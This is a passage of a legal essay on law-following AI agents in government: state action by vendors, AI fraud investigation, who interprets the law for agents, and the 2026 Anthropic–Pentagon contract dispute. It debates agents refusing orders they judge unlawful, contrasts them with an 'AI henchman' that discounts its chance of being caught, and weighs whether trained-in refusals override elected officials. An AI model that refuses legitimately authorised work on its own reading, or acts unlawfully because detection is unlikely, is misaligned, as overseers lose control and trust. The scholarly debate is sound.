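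The claimants sued state officials and three companies that had worked on the system: FAST Enterprises, SAS Institute and CSG Government Solutions. In 2018 the trial court refused to dismiss the constitutional claims against the companies. FAST did not dispute that it was a state actor. CSG's contract gave it managerial authority over the project, and it mentored state employees. SAS argued that it was only an independent contractor that had supplied software, but its contract also required it to configure, test, repair and maintain its part of the system.

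Crawford and Schultz use such cases to distinguish between supplying a tool, such as an X-ray machine for a prison hospital, and exercising judgement, as the doctor in *West* did when he decided how to treat a prisoner. They think an AI system resembles the doctor when it supplies the reasoning behind an official decision. One of their examples is software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores the danger to a child from 1 to 20 to help welfare workers decide whether to intervene.

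Crawford and Schultz also have practical reasons for treating vendors as state actors. Officials often cannot explain or repair the software they buy. When teachers in Houston challenged a system that evaluated them, no one in the school district could explain its results, and the vendor treated the method as a trade secret. If the vendor is a party to the lawsuit, a court can order it to disclose how the system works and to fix it. Victims may also have no remedy under other law. The Michigan court dismissed the claims against CSG and SAS for negligence, defective products and conspiracy, leaving only the constitutional claims. Crawford and Schultz accept that there would be less need to treat vendors as state actors if legislatures filled such gaps.

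Their reading of the cases is open to challenge. In *Halleck*, the Court listed the administration of insurance payments among the functions that are not exclusive to government. It had held in 1999 that private insurers were not state actors when they withheld payments for injured workers' treatment under a state scheme. One can distinguish that case because the insurers were making decisions about their own money, whereas MiDAS was used to make decisions about the state's money. Crawford and Schultz also have a good reply about exclusivity: the prisoner in *West* had nowhere else to go. A person whom the unemployment agency accuses of fraud cannot take her claim elsewhere either.

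Lower courts have been cautious about treating ordinary contractors as the state. Bradley's *Smucker's Out of a Jam* (2023), a law firm's commentary, describes a case against Smucker's, a food company that sold goods to the federal government. An executive order required some contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and workers who objected on religious grounds sued the company under the Constitution. A federal appeals court held unanimously that a federal contract did not make the company a state actor. Making jam is not a government function, so the case is weak evidence about a company that decides who committed fraud.

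The 2018 ruling on MiDAS was also preliminary, because the court had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true. The Eastern District of Michigan records that FAST and CSG later argued that the software had not decided the claims by itself and that they had not caused the harm. They failed to get the case dismissed, and the court's *Cahoo v. Fast Enters. LLC* reports that they were also denied judgment without a trial. When the case last reached the federal appeals court, in 2023, the appeal concerned two state supervisors and a woman who wanted to join the lawsuit. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) notes that claims against two companies were still pending, so the ruling did not settle whether their role made them state actors.

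A more recent case about private employers supports the distinction between tools and decision-makers. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant claimed that Workday's software had discriminated against him when screening his applications to many employers. A federal court in California allowed him to sue Workday as the employers' agent because he alleged that its software took part in deciding whom to reject. The judge contrasted the software with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants. The case concerned employment law, not the Constitution, but a court could reason similarly when deciding whether a vendor was a state actor.

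The distinction has become harder to apply since 2019. Crawford and Schultz exempt general-purpose AI, which then seemed to separate office software from systems like MiDAS. Now a contractor can build a fraud investigator by giving instructions and database access to another company's general-purpose model. The contractor resembles the doctor in *West*. The model's developer may not know that the agency exists, yet the model supplies most of the reasoning. Crawford and Schultz's exemption would probably cover the developer, which seems right if the developer had no part in setting up the agent, but wrong if its engineers spent six months adapting the model to the agency's work.

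### Four ways to investigate benefits fraud

An AI agent might compare benefit claims with employers' records, bank data and social media, and report people who may have been overpaid. A government agency could obtain these findings in four ways.

**When the agency runs the agent,** the Constitution clearly applies. In a 2019 appeal over MiDAS, state officials argued that the software, rather than they, had caused the harm. The appeals court replied, in a passage that the Eastern District of Michigan later quoted, that "MiDAS did not create itself". Officials had set it up, overseen it and enforced its findings. The court also refused to require an earlier case about similar software, because such a requirement would give officials "a roadmap for evasion" whenever they adopted a new technology.

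That did not guarantee the claimants a remedy. By 2023 only four remained, and the evidence showed that the agency had given each of them notices and a chance to appeal before it took any money. The Sixth Circuit granted the two supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate.

**A contractor runs the agent for the agency.** The contractor is probably a state actor if its agent decides who committed fraud and the agency only collects the money. This is less certain if an official makes the final decision. In *Blum*, it mattered that doctors, not the state's form, determined what care patients needed. A contractor could similarly argue that an official, not its agent, decided who had committed fraud. If the official only rubber-stamps the findings, her signature should not protect the contractor, so a court should look at how often she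 rejects a finding and whether she has time to read the file. In either case, the agency remains responsible for its own decisions.

Using a contractor can help the victim. The AI warden in O'Keefe and colleagues' example left the prisoner with nobody to sue. Under *West*, if a company had run the warden under contract, the prisoner could probably have sued the company for violating his rights. He would usually have to show that the violation came from the company's own policy or custom, but the instructions it gave the agent might be good evidence of one. Such suits are available only against contractors for states and cities, because in 2001 the Supreme Court refused to allow constitutional damages claims against companies working for the federal government.

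A firm whose AI agent collects data for many customers does not become a state actor by selling some of it to the government, but it may become one if a government agency tells it whom to investigate. The Fourth Amendment applies to a private search when the searcher acts as the government's "agent or instrument", a test that the Supreme Court used in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to conduct some drug tests on workers and permitted them to conduct others. The Court treated even the optional tests as government searches because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the results.

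Many data sales fall between these examples. An agency might buy a yearly subscription, and the firm, knowing what the agency wants, might have its AI agent look for signs of benefits fraud. Nobody ordered this work, but the firm would not do it without the agency's money. A court could treat it as a government search under *Skinner*, though *Halleck* makes it easy to treat it as an ordinary contract.

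It is also uncertain when the purchase itself violates the Constitution. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a long record of a customer's movements. The Court did not decide whether they may buy similar records from a willing seller.

**A firm volunteers a tip.** A bank's AI agent may notice that a customer who receives benefits has a second salary, and the bank may report it. The Fourth Amendment does not normally restrict a private party that searches on its own initiative, but the prospect of a government reward can change that. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), an airline employee opened a suspicious piece of luggage because he hoped for payment from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had paid him for earlier tips. A federal appeals court held that he had acted as the government's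 instrument. If an agency offered firms a share of every overpayment they uncovered, courts might treat a much larger number of private searches as the government's.

Courts also disagree about what officials may do with a tip from a machine. Google's software compares users' files with known images of child abuse and reports matches, often before any employee has looked at the files. Appeals courts have accepted that Google acts privately in doing this. But in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), one appeals court held that an officer needed a warrant to open the files because he would see more than the software had reported. Another had reached the opposite result in *United States v. Miller* (2020) because the match was so reliable that opening the file revealed almost nothing new. An AI agent's suspicion of benefits fraud is much less reliable than a match between two identical files, so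 even under *Miller*'s reasoning, officials might need their own legal grounds to open private records to check it.

### Public functions in Britain and private law in Germany

In Britain, section 6 of the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to violate rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. "Public authority" includes anyone with "functions of a public nature", except when the act in question is private. When Parliament debated the Act, the Lord Chancellor gave the example of a security company that runs a prison and also guards commercial premises. The company must respect Convention rights in the prison but not, under this section, at the commercial sites. This is a helpful model for an AI company with public and private customers, because the company's duties depend on the job it is doing.

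Judges have still had trouble deciding which functions are public. They consider whether the body receives public money, uses statutory powers, takes the place of government or provides a public service. In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), a council paid for a woman with Alzheimer's disease to live in a private care home, and the home wanted to remove her. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the home was not performing a public function. The majority treated the home as a company providing a service for money under a contract, but the dissenting judges gave more weight to the fact that the state had arranged and funded care for a vulnerable person. Parliament extended the Act to such residents the following year, but the change applied only to care homes. A contractor whose AI agent investigated benefits claimants would probably be performing a public function if the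 agent used statutory powers to demand information. If the agent only analysed data that the department had supplied, the contractor could cite *YL* to argue that its function was not public.

German courts give constitutional rights some effect even in disputes between private parties. In 1950 Erich Lüth, the head of Hamburg's press office, called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. Film companies obtained an injunction against Lüth under a private-law rule against intentionally harming others in an immoral way. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for Lüth. It held that basic rights mainly protect people against the state, but also express values that judges must consider when interpreting private law. The civil court had therefore been wrong to call the boycott immoral without giving enough weight to freedom of expression.

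Lawyers call this the indirect effect of rights between private parties. The company remains a private party with rights of its own, which a judge must weigh against the other side's. But the effect can be considerable when a company controls access to something important. In 2018 the Constitutional Court considered the case of a football supporter banned from stadiums across Germany. He lost, but the court said the organisers of such events need an objective reason for a ban and must normally give the person a hearing. If a bank's agent wrongly labelled a customer a benefits cheat and the bank closed her account, a German court could use similar reasoning, although the courts have not yet said how far the principle extends.

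Germany is stricter when the state owns the company. In 2011 the Constitutional Court held that basic rights directly bound the company that ran Frankfurt airport, because public bodies owned most of its shares. So a German government could not avoid those rights by setting up its own company to run an AI agent.

The table shows whether constitutional or human rights would directly bind whoever runs the fraud agent. Several answers are predictions. In every arrangement, the agency must respect people's rights when it acts on the agent's findings.

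| Who runs the agent | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A contractor | Probably, if its agent in effect decides; uncertain if an official does | Probably, if it uses statutory powers; uncertain if it only analyses data | Yes, if the state controls it or a statute gives it public powers; otherwise mainly through the agency |
| A firm that sells data | Usually not; uncertain if it gathers data to suit the agency | Probably not | No, but rights affect the private law that applies to it |
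| A firm that volunteers a tip | No, unless the agency encouraged or rewarded the search | Probably not | No, with the same indirect effect |

### Whom rights bind and who needs authority

The state-action doctrine and the legality principle both separate the state from private parties. The state-action doctrine determines who must respect constitutional rights, while the legality principle determines who needs a legal basis for acting, whether or not the act affects anyone's rights. In *Fewings*, for example, the stag hunters won without needing a constitutional right to hunt.

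An official can also be a state actor while doing something he has no legal authority to do. In *Monroe v. Pape* (1961), Chicago police officers broke into a family's home without a warrant and ransacked it. The Supreme Court held that the family could sue the officers for abusing state power even if state law forbade what they had done. Halifax's messengers similarly acted for the government without legal power to search. The "actual authority" in *Lindke* is therefore different from the authority that the legality principle requires. Freed's authority to post city news could make his page official without making it lawful for him to block a critic from it.

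If an American court calls a contractor a state actor, the contractor must not violate certain rights, for instance by taking money from a claimant without notice. But it does not necessarily need a statute before it compares two spreadsheets. A contractor designing an AI agent therefore has to ask separately what the government agency may do and whether the agency may delegate that work.

A German court decided a case on the second of these questions in 2020. The city of Frankfurt had used uniformed staff from a private company to record parking offences. The Higher Regional Court threw out a €15 fine because punishing such offences is the state's job and no law allowed the city to hand the work to a company. Nobody had to show that the driver was innocent or that the company had violated his basic rights. A city that paid a company's AI agent to find parking offences would have the same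 problem.

American law is more permissive. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a scheme in which a private company helps a federal agency calculate charges on telephone companies. The Court found no improper delegation to the company, because the company only advised the agency, which kept the power to decide. That reasoning would be harder for an agency to rely on if it let a contractor's AI agent make final fraud findings.

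The legality principle is especially useful where the state-action doctrine does not apply. A data firm needs no statute to run its agent, and may not be a state actor when it sells the results. But where the legality principle covers such acts, the agency needs legal authority to buy the data and use it against someone, whoever gathered it. The British government obtained statutory authority when it wanted banks to look for benefit recipients who might not qualify. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions require banks to search for accounts that show certain signs, such as savings above the limit for a benefit. Parliament could debate that search and set conditions for it. It would have had much less control if the department had quietly bought the same information.

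### One model with public and private users

The same model can check claims for a benefits agency and help a claimant's lawyer challenge the result. If its developer trained it to act only with positive legal authority, the lawyer could hardly use it, so the stricter rule has to depend on the job the agent is doing. O'Keefe and colleagues frame their proposal this way, calling for law-following agents in "high-stakes deployment settings, such as government" rather than for a special kind of model.

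Someone has to tell the agent whether it is working for the state. Relying on an official's word would be unsafe, because he could open a personal account and claim to be a private researcher. It is safer to go by what the agent can access, as with the park authority's leaflet agent. Any agent that can open an agency's records would get the stricter settings, and individual officials could not change them. An official could still use a private agent on public websites, but the stricter settings would cover tax files and benefit claims, where he could do the most damage.

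A contractor with both public and private customers has a further problem if its agent keeps everything it learns in one memory. Suppose the agent investigates fraud for an agency and screens tenants for landlords. The agency's restrictions would mean little if the agent could search a claimant's social life for a landlord and then use the result when reviewing her benefits. Freed's Facebook page raised a similar difficulty. He could block Lindke only from the whole page, and the Supreme Court warned that an official who mixes personal and official posts risks greater liability. A contractor could avoid this by keeping separate memories for public and private work, or by applying the stricter rule to everything in a shared one.

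### Outsourcing to escape the stricter rules

If agencies' own agents face stricter rules than private ones, agencies have a reason to buy results from a company's agent instead of running their own. Outsourcing has already let governments avoid some constitutional duties. Crawford and Schultz cite a private school in Maine that served as a local public high school. A federal appeals court held in 2002 that the school was not a state actor when it disciplined a pupil, so he could not bring a constitutional claim against it. Courts have treated some charter schools, which are also publicly funded and privately managed, as state actors. The ACLU said *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* raised the question of whether a government can evade constitutional limits by privatising a programme while controlling how the private operator runs it. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that a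 company becomes a state actor if it agrees to take over a government's constitutional responsibilities. The majority took a narrower approach, which leaves governments more room to evade constitutional limits.

A statute can cover firms that the state-action doctrine does not. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's proposed funding condition would cover the AI agents that federal agencies buy and use. As described, it might not cover an agency that paid a firm for a list of suspected cheats, because the agency would have bought only the list. Congress could extend the condition to any AI agent whose findings a federal agency commissions for use against identifiable people. The firm would then have to show that its agent had passed the same test, whether or not a court would call the firm a state actor.

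Data that firms gather for other customers is harder to cover. Requiring every data seller to test its agents in case an agency became a customer would impose public duties on much of the private economy. A narrower rule could apply when the agency specifies the people or the signs of fraud to look for, or when government is the main buyer. Firms could still anticipate what agencies wanted, so agencies should also have to record where the data they buy came from and which legal rule allowed them to use it.

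It makes little sense to regulate people or companies that volunteer tips. A neighbour who suspects fraud may report it without first testing his AI assistant, and a bank may have good reasons to look for dishonest customers. The agency can control how it responds. It could refuse to base payment for tips on results, and it could confirm the suspicion with evidence it had legal authority to collect before stopping anyone's benefit.

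## Who decides what the law allows a government agent to do

An agency that may act only within its legal authority must know what that authority covers. Suppose a statute lets a federal agency collect records "relevant to an investigation". A suspect attended a public meeting, and an official tells an AI agent to get phone location records for everyone who was there. The agency has no authority to collect most of the records if "relevant" means connected with the suspect, but it may collect them all if the word means possibly useful. A duty to act lawfully restrains the official only on the narrower reading, so it matters a great deal who chooses the reading.

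The agent could interpret the statute on its own, predict how a court would rule, accept the executive's legal advice, or refer the question to an independent lawyer or judge. The table compares these options in the situations most likely to cause trouble.

| Who interprets | If the law is unclear | If no court is likely to hear the question | If the interpreter is the body being restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
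| The agent | It picks a reading, possibly an eccentric one | It can still reach an answer | The agency may choose the model and write its instructions |
| A court, as the agent predicts it | The agent estimates the chance of each ruling | The agent has few rulings to learn from | The court is independent, but the agency may control what the agent knows |
| The executive's lawyers | They can choose any reading they can defend | They have the last word in practice | The limit is as strict as they make it |
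| An independent lawyer or judge | Someone decides, after a delay | A lawyer can still advise, but a US federal court usually cannot | Much depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the interpreter |

### The agent's own reading

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own judgement might reach radically unorthodox legal conclusions and act on them, and so threaten the stability of the legal order. An agent with a strange theory of what "relevant" means could apply it to every investigation in the country by the next morning, whereas a law professor with the same theory can publish an article about it. Some legal questions may also have no right answer, and an agent that picked one anyway would be making law.

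The advantage of this option is that an agent can interpret a rule even if no judge ever will, and it need not accept the opinion of the agency's lawyers. But the agency can still influence the result. Models disagree about what rules require, as He and colleagues found, so an official who disliked one model's reading could try others until one gave a reading he liked.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask how anyone could tell a good-faith interpretation from a rationalisation. A partial test is to give the agent the same statute and facts twice and change only what its user wants. If the agent reads "relevant" broadly for an official who wants the records, and narrowly for one who wants an excuse not to collect them, it is rationalising. An agent that passes this test could still misread the statute, but it would misread it the same way for every user.

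### Predicting a court

O'Keefe and colleagues find it more intuitively appealing for an agent to act on its prediction of how a court would likely decide. This ties the agent's decisions to the judgment of people with recognised authority to settle legal disputes. When the law is unclear, the agent can report, for example, a 60% chance that the agency would win, and then stop or ask for advice.

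When an agent makes this prediction, O'Keefe and colleagues would not let it consider that it could bribe a judge, hide evidence, commit perjury or persuade the president to pardon it, even though such things affect real cases. They compare this to the "Erie guess," in which a federal judge applying state law predicts how the state's highest court would rule on a point it has not settled. The federal judge could not properly base that prediction on the fact that a swing judge on that court was easy to bribe.

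The agent should also ignore the chance that nobody will sue. Let *h* be the chance that a court hears the question, and *u* the chance that it finds the act unlawful if it does. The agency's chance of losing is then *hu*. For secret surveillance, *h* might be 1% and *u* 70%, so the chance of losing would be only 0.7%. A law-following agent should base its decision on the 70%, not on the 0.7% that an AI henchman would use.

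*u* is hard to estimate when courts never rule on the subject. O'Keefe and colleagues note that many legal rules bind the executive but are unlikely to come before a court, and they doubt that an agent could reason about these rules by prediction. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), for example, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the challengers could not show that the government would intercept their communications. It did not decide whether the surveillance was constitutional. An agent that learned from who won would count the case as a win for the surveillance law, so agents have to predict how a court would rule on legality, not just who would win the lawsuit.

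A government agent's designers must also choose which court it should predict, because courts can disagree. In *Bridges*, the High Court approved the police's use of facial recognition, but the Court of Appeal did not. Predicting the highest court would give an agency an excuse to ignore any trial judge whose ruling it expected to overturn on appeal, so an agent should obey any judgment that binds its agency, whatever it expects a higher court to do.

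### The president's lawyers

The US president may issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. As O'Keefe and colleagues explain, presidents usually delegate this power to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Department of Justice. If two departments disagree about a statute, or the White House wants to know whether a plan is legal, OLC can give an answer that officials treat as binding. It publishes some of its opinions and keeps others secret.

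Without this arrangement, the tax authority and the police could apply opposite readings of the same statute. A central office also has experience with questions that courts rarely hear, such as when a president may use military force. An AI agent that followed the office's advice would interpret the law as its human colleagues do, and voters would know whom to blame.

But the president appoints the head of OLC and can dismiss him. In August 2002 OLC secretly advised that physical pain amounted to torture under a federal criminal statute only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. The CIA was already planning harsh interrogations of terrorism suspects. OLC withdrew the opinion in June 2004, after it leaked. In 2009 the attorney general said that his department would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith and within OLC's advice. An agent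 that took "lawful" to mean "approved by OLC" would have accepted the 2002 opinion and had no way to discover the mistake.

OLC sometimes refuses to approve what a president wants to do. In March 2004 its head, Jack Goldsmith, concluded that part of a secret surveillance programme had no adequate legal basis. President George W. Bush renewed the programme anyway, but changed it after senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. The legal advice restrained him partly because people he needed were willing to resign over it. AI agents that deferred to the president's interpretation of the law would not put a president under that pressure.

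Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed on 18 February 2025, made the executive's control over legal interpretation explicit. Most of the order concerns White House supervision of independent regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Employees may not present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States without permission from the president or written permission from the attorney general.

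The order does not mention AI agents, and an agent is not an employee, but the officials who configure it are. They could hardly instruct it to apply a reading that the attorney general had rejected. It is less clear whether an agent would violate the order by declining a task. An agent that refuses to collect location records is not presenting the United States' view of the law to a court or the public. But an administration could argue that the opinions control how officials do their jobs, and that an agent doing an official's job should follow them too.

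The order does not claim to override court judgments, and a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. Courts also owe the executive less deference than they once did. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges need not accept an agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous. But the executive's reading may bind every official for years before a court rejects it, or indefinitely where no court can hear the question.

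### Asking an independent lawyer or judge

An agent could refer doubtful questions to someone outside the agency. Britain already requires outside review of telephone tapping, which the government once carried out with no statute at all. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's interception warrant normally takes effect only after approval by a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge. In an urgent case the tapping may begin first, but the commissioner must review it within three working days. A government AI agent could similarly send the commissioner the request and the rule it relied on, then wait for a decision before acting.

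American federal judges could not answer an agent's legal questions on request, because the Constitution limits them to real cases and disputes. The Supreme Court's justices declined to give President Washington legal advice in 1793 partly for this reason. Canada's government, by contrast, may ask its Supreme Court for an opinion before anyone sues. Congress could give American judges a role by requiring agents to apply for something like a warrant, which judges already grant without hearing from the other side. For questions that don't suit a warrant application, Congress could appoint independent lawyers to answer them.

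A judge who hears only the government can make serious mistakes. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and heard only from government lawyers, let the government collect records of most Americans' phone calls under a statute covering records "relevant to an authorized investigation". The public learned of the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the collection. Congress then ended the bulk collection and provided for outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. Outside lawyers would also need to argue against an agent's referral, because the people whose records it requested would not know to object.

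An independent lawyer also needs protection from pressure or dismissal for giving an unwelcome answer. Robodebt's later legal opinion came from a lawyer under pressure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by statute. A lawyer whom the agency could dismiss in the same way would be little more independent than the agency's own lawyers.

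A judge whose ruling binds every government AI agent has great power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge who could change how all law-following agents read the law. Even an honest judge with unusual views could cause more harm than in a decentralised system, and the pressure on judges would grow with the stakes. They suggest that a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from across the country, should be the first to hear disputes about the law governing these agents. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels because the decisions need unusually wide public acceptance.

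A little arithmetic shows when such a panel would help. Suppose a share *q* of judges hold a mistaken view and each votes independently. One random judge is wrong with probability *q*, while a majority of three is wrong with probability

3*q*² − 2*q*³.

If 10% of judges hold a mistaken view of the law, a three-judge panel deciding by majority reduces the risk of error from 10% to 2.8%. If 60% hold it, the panel raises the risk from 60% to 64.8%. Panels protect against eccentric judges but not against mistakes that most judges share. Random selection does more than the number of judges to prevent litigants from choosing a sympathetic court, because a litigant who can choose freely needs to find only one judge who agrees.

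Designers who relied on prediction would face this problem even without a special court. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted trial judges' power to issue orders protecting people who are not parties to a case. But an agent that predicts how courts will rule would probably adjust to any new ruling, and if every agency used the same model, the ruling could affect people across the country within hours. The effect would spread more slowly if agents had to give a single trial decision limited weight outside the case until an appeal court or a panel confirmed it.

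### Whether Congress may require agents that refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a statute could require the executive to use agents that would sometimes reject the president's interpretation of the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that such a statute would not intrude on the president's authority. They want those arguments to be airtight because the current Supreme Court is so receptive to broad claims of executive power.

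Precedent offers some support. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), Congress had told the postmaster general to pay some mail contractors whatever another official found they were owed, and he refused to pay the full amount. The Supreme Court held that he had to pay it all, because Congress may give an executive officer duties that are controlled by law and not by the president. Congress also protects federal employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law. Because Congress need not fund AI agents at all, a condition on that funding is easier to defend.

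An agent's refusal would also leave the president's legal opinion in force. The statute would deny the president one tool, as a ban on a weapon would. Officials would still be bound by the opinion, and one of them could carry out the act in person. That official could later face a court or a congressional committee. If the act violated a statute, the claim of presidential power behind it would be at its weakest under Justice Jackson's approach in *Youngstown*.

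On the other side, the Constitution vests the executive power in the president and makes him responsible for the faithful execution of the laws. He can hardly do that if software follows someone else's view of what the laws mean. When a statute is truly ambiguous, Congress has not decided the question, so an agent's refusal would enforce the reading of whoever built or tested the agent, and voters cannot remove those people. The argument that a human could act instead would also be weaker once agents had replaced most of the humans.

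Some presidential powers are beyond Congress's control. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let citizens born in Jerusalem have Israel listed as their birthplace on their passports. It held that only the president may recognise foreign states, so Congress could not make him contradict his own position. A law that made diplomatic agents refuse to follow his position on recognition would presumably fail too. Putting the requirement in a funding statute would not make it valid, since Congress cannot use its control of money to do what the Constitution forbids.

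The case for letting Congress decide is therefore stronger if the agent's duty to refuse is narrow. Under military law, soldiers must normally presume that orders are lawful, but obedience is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known that the order was illegal. Congress could similarly require an agent to reject an executive interpretation only if it contradicted a binding court judgment or the plain words of a statute. In closer cases the agent would accept the interpretation, record its doubts and notify an independent reviewer. This rule would stop an agent from carrying out an order to kill a political rival, but probably not from collecting location records under a broad reading of "relevant".

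### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over a contract term. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's usage policy for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in all its contracts for AI services.

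The department could reasonably say that such a term has limits, because courts, Congress and the Constitution define what is lawful, and a contract cannot legalise a crime. But the term adds no restriction to those the department already has, and the department's own lawyers will usually decide first whether a use is lawful. If the use is secret, they may be the only ones who ever decide. Their advice may be careful and honest, but the term does not ensure that it is.

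"Lawful" also has a different meaning on each side of the legality principle. Every gap in surveillance law favours the department if a lawful use is one that no law forbids, but a gap is a reason to stop if the department needs positive authority for each use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned about such gaps and wrote to the department that AI changes what is possible with surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". This question matters less to the dispute over autonomous weapons, because Anthropic's main objection was that Claude was not reliable enough for them.

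The government objected that a private company should not decide such matters. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". President Trump wrote that it wanted to make the department obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, complained of terms that would restrict the department more than the law does. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. These objections are serious because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and another company might use the same freedom to obstruct a policy that most people support.

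Amodei replied that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, and that its limits reflected how its models behave and fail. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. A restriction that a customer knows in advance and can avoid by buying elsewhere is much weaker than a veto. But Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which is not a technical reason. And according to Michael, its leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call for permission in real time for any exception. That would have been closer to the veto Hegseth described.

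On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since reviewed the government's measures. In August the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair procedure. It also held that the designation violated a statute about sabotage by an "adversary", but it accepted that Hegseth's department may choose its own AI supplier.

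In September the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld Anthropic's exclusion 2–1 under a different statute. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. It also rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

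The courts emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control over its models. The California court found that the limits in the department's usage policy were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the D.C. Circuit's majority feared that Anthropic could enforce its limits through training, so that a defence system might "fail to engage". Both courts can be right, because a company that cannot change a model it has delivered can still train the next one differently. The department tests each new model before using it, but a test might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare situations.

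Neither case depended on whether any particular surveillance would be lawful. The D.C. Circuit's majority referred to functions that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The phrase is about what the department thinks its contract permits, and it would be a stretch to read it as a ruling that the department decides what the law permits.

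The decision could still discourage companies from building law-following agents for the government. Suppose a company trained its agent to refuse orders it judged illegal, and the department judged one of those orders lawful. On the majority's reasoning, the department might treat the training as manipulation, even if a court later agreed with the company. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably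 grant it.

Congress could address much of what each side fears by writing the limits itself. If a statute specified which surveillance an AI agent may carry out and required the agent to refuse the rest, the company would no longer be imposing its own policy on an elected government, and the department could no longer treat whatever the law doesn't mention as permitted. The department's lawyers would still interpret the statute, so Congress would also have to let someone outside the department see and challenge their interpretation.
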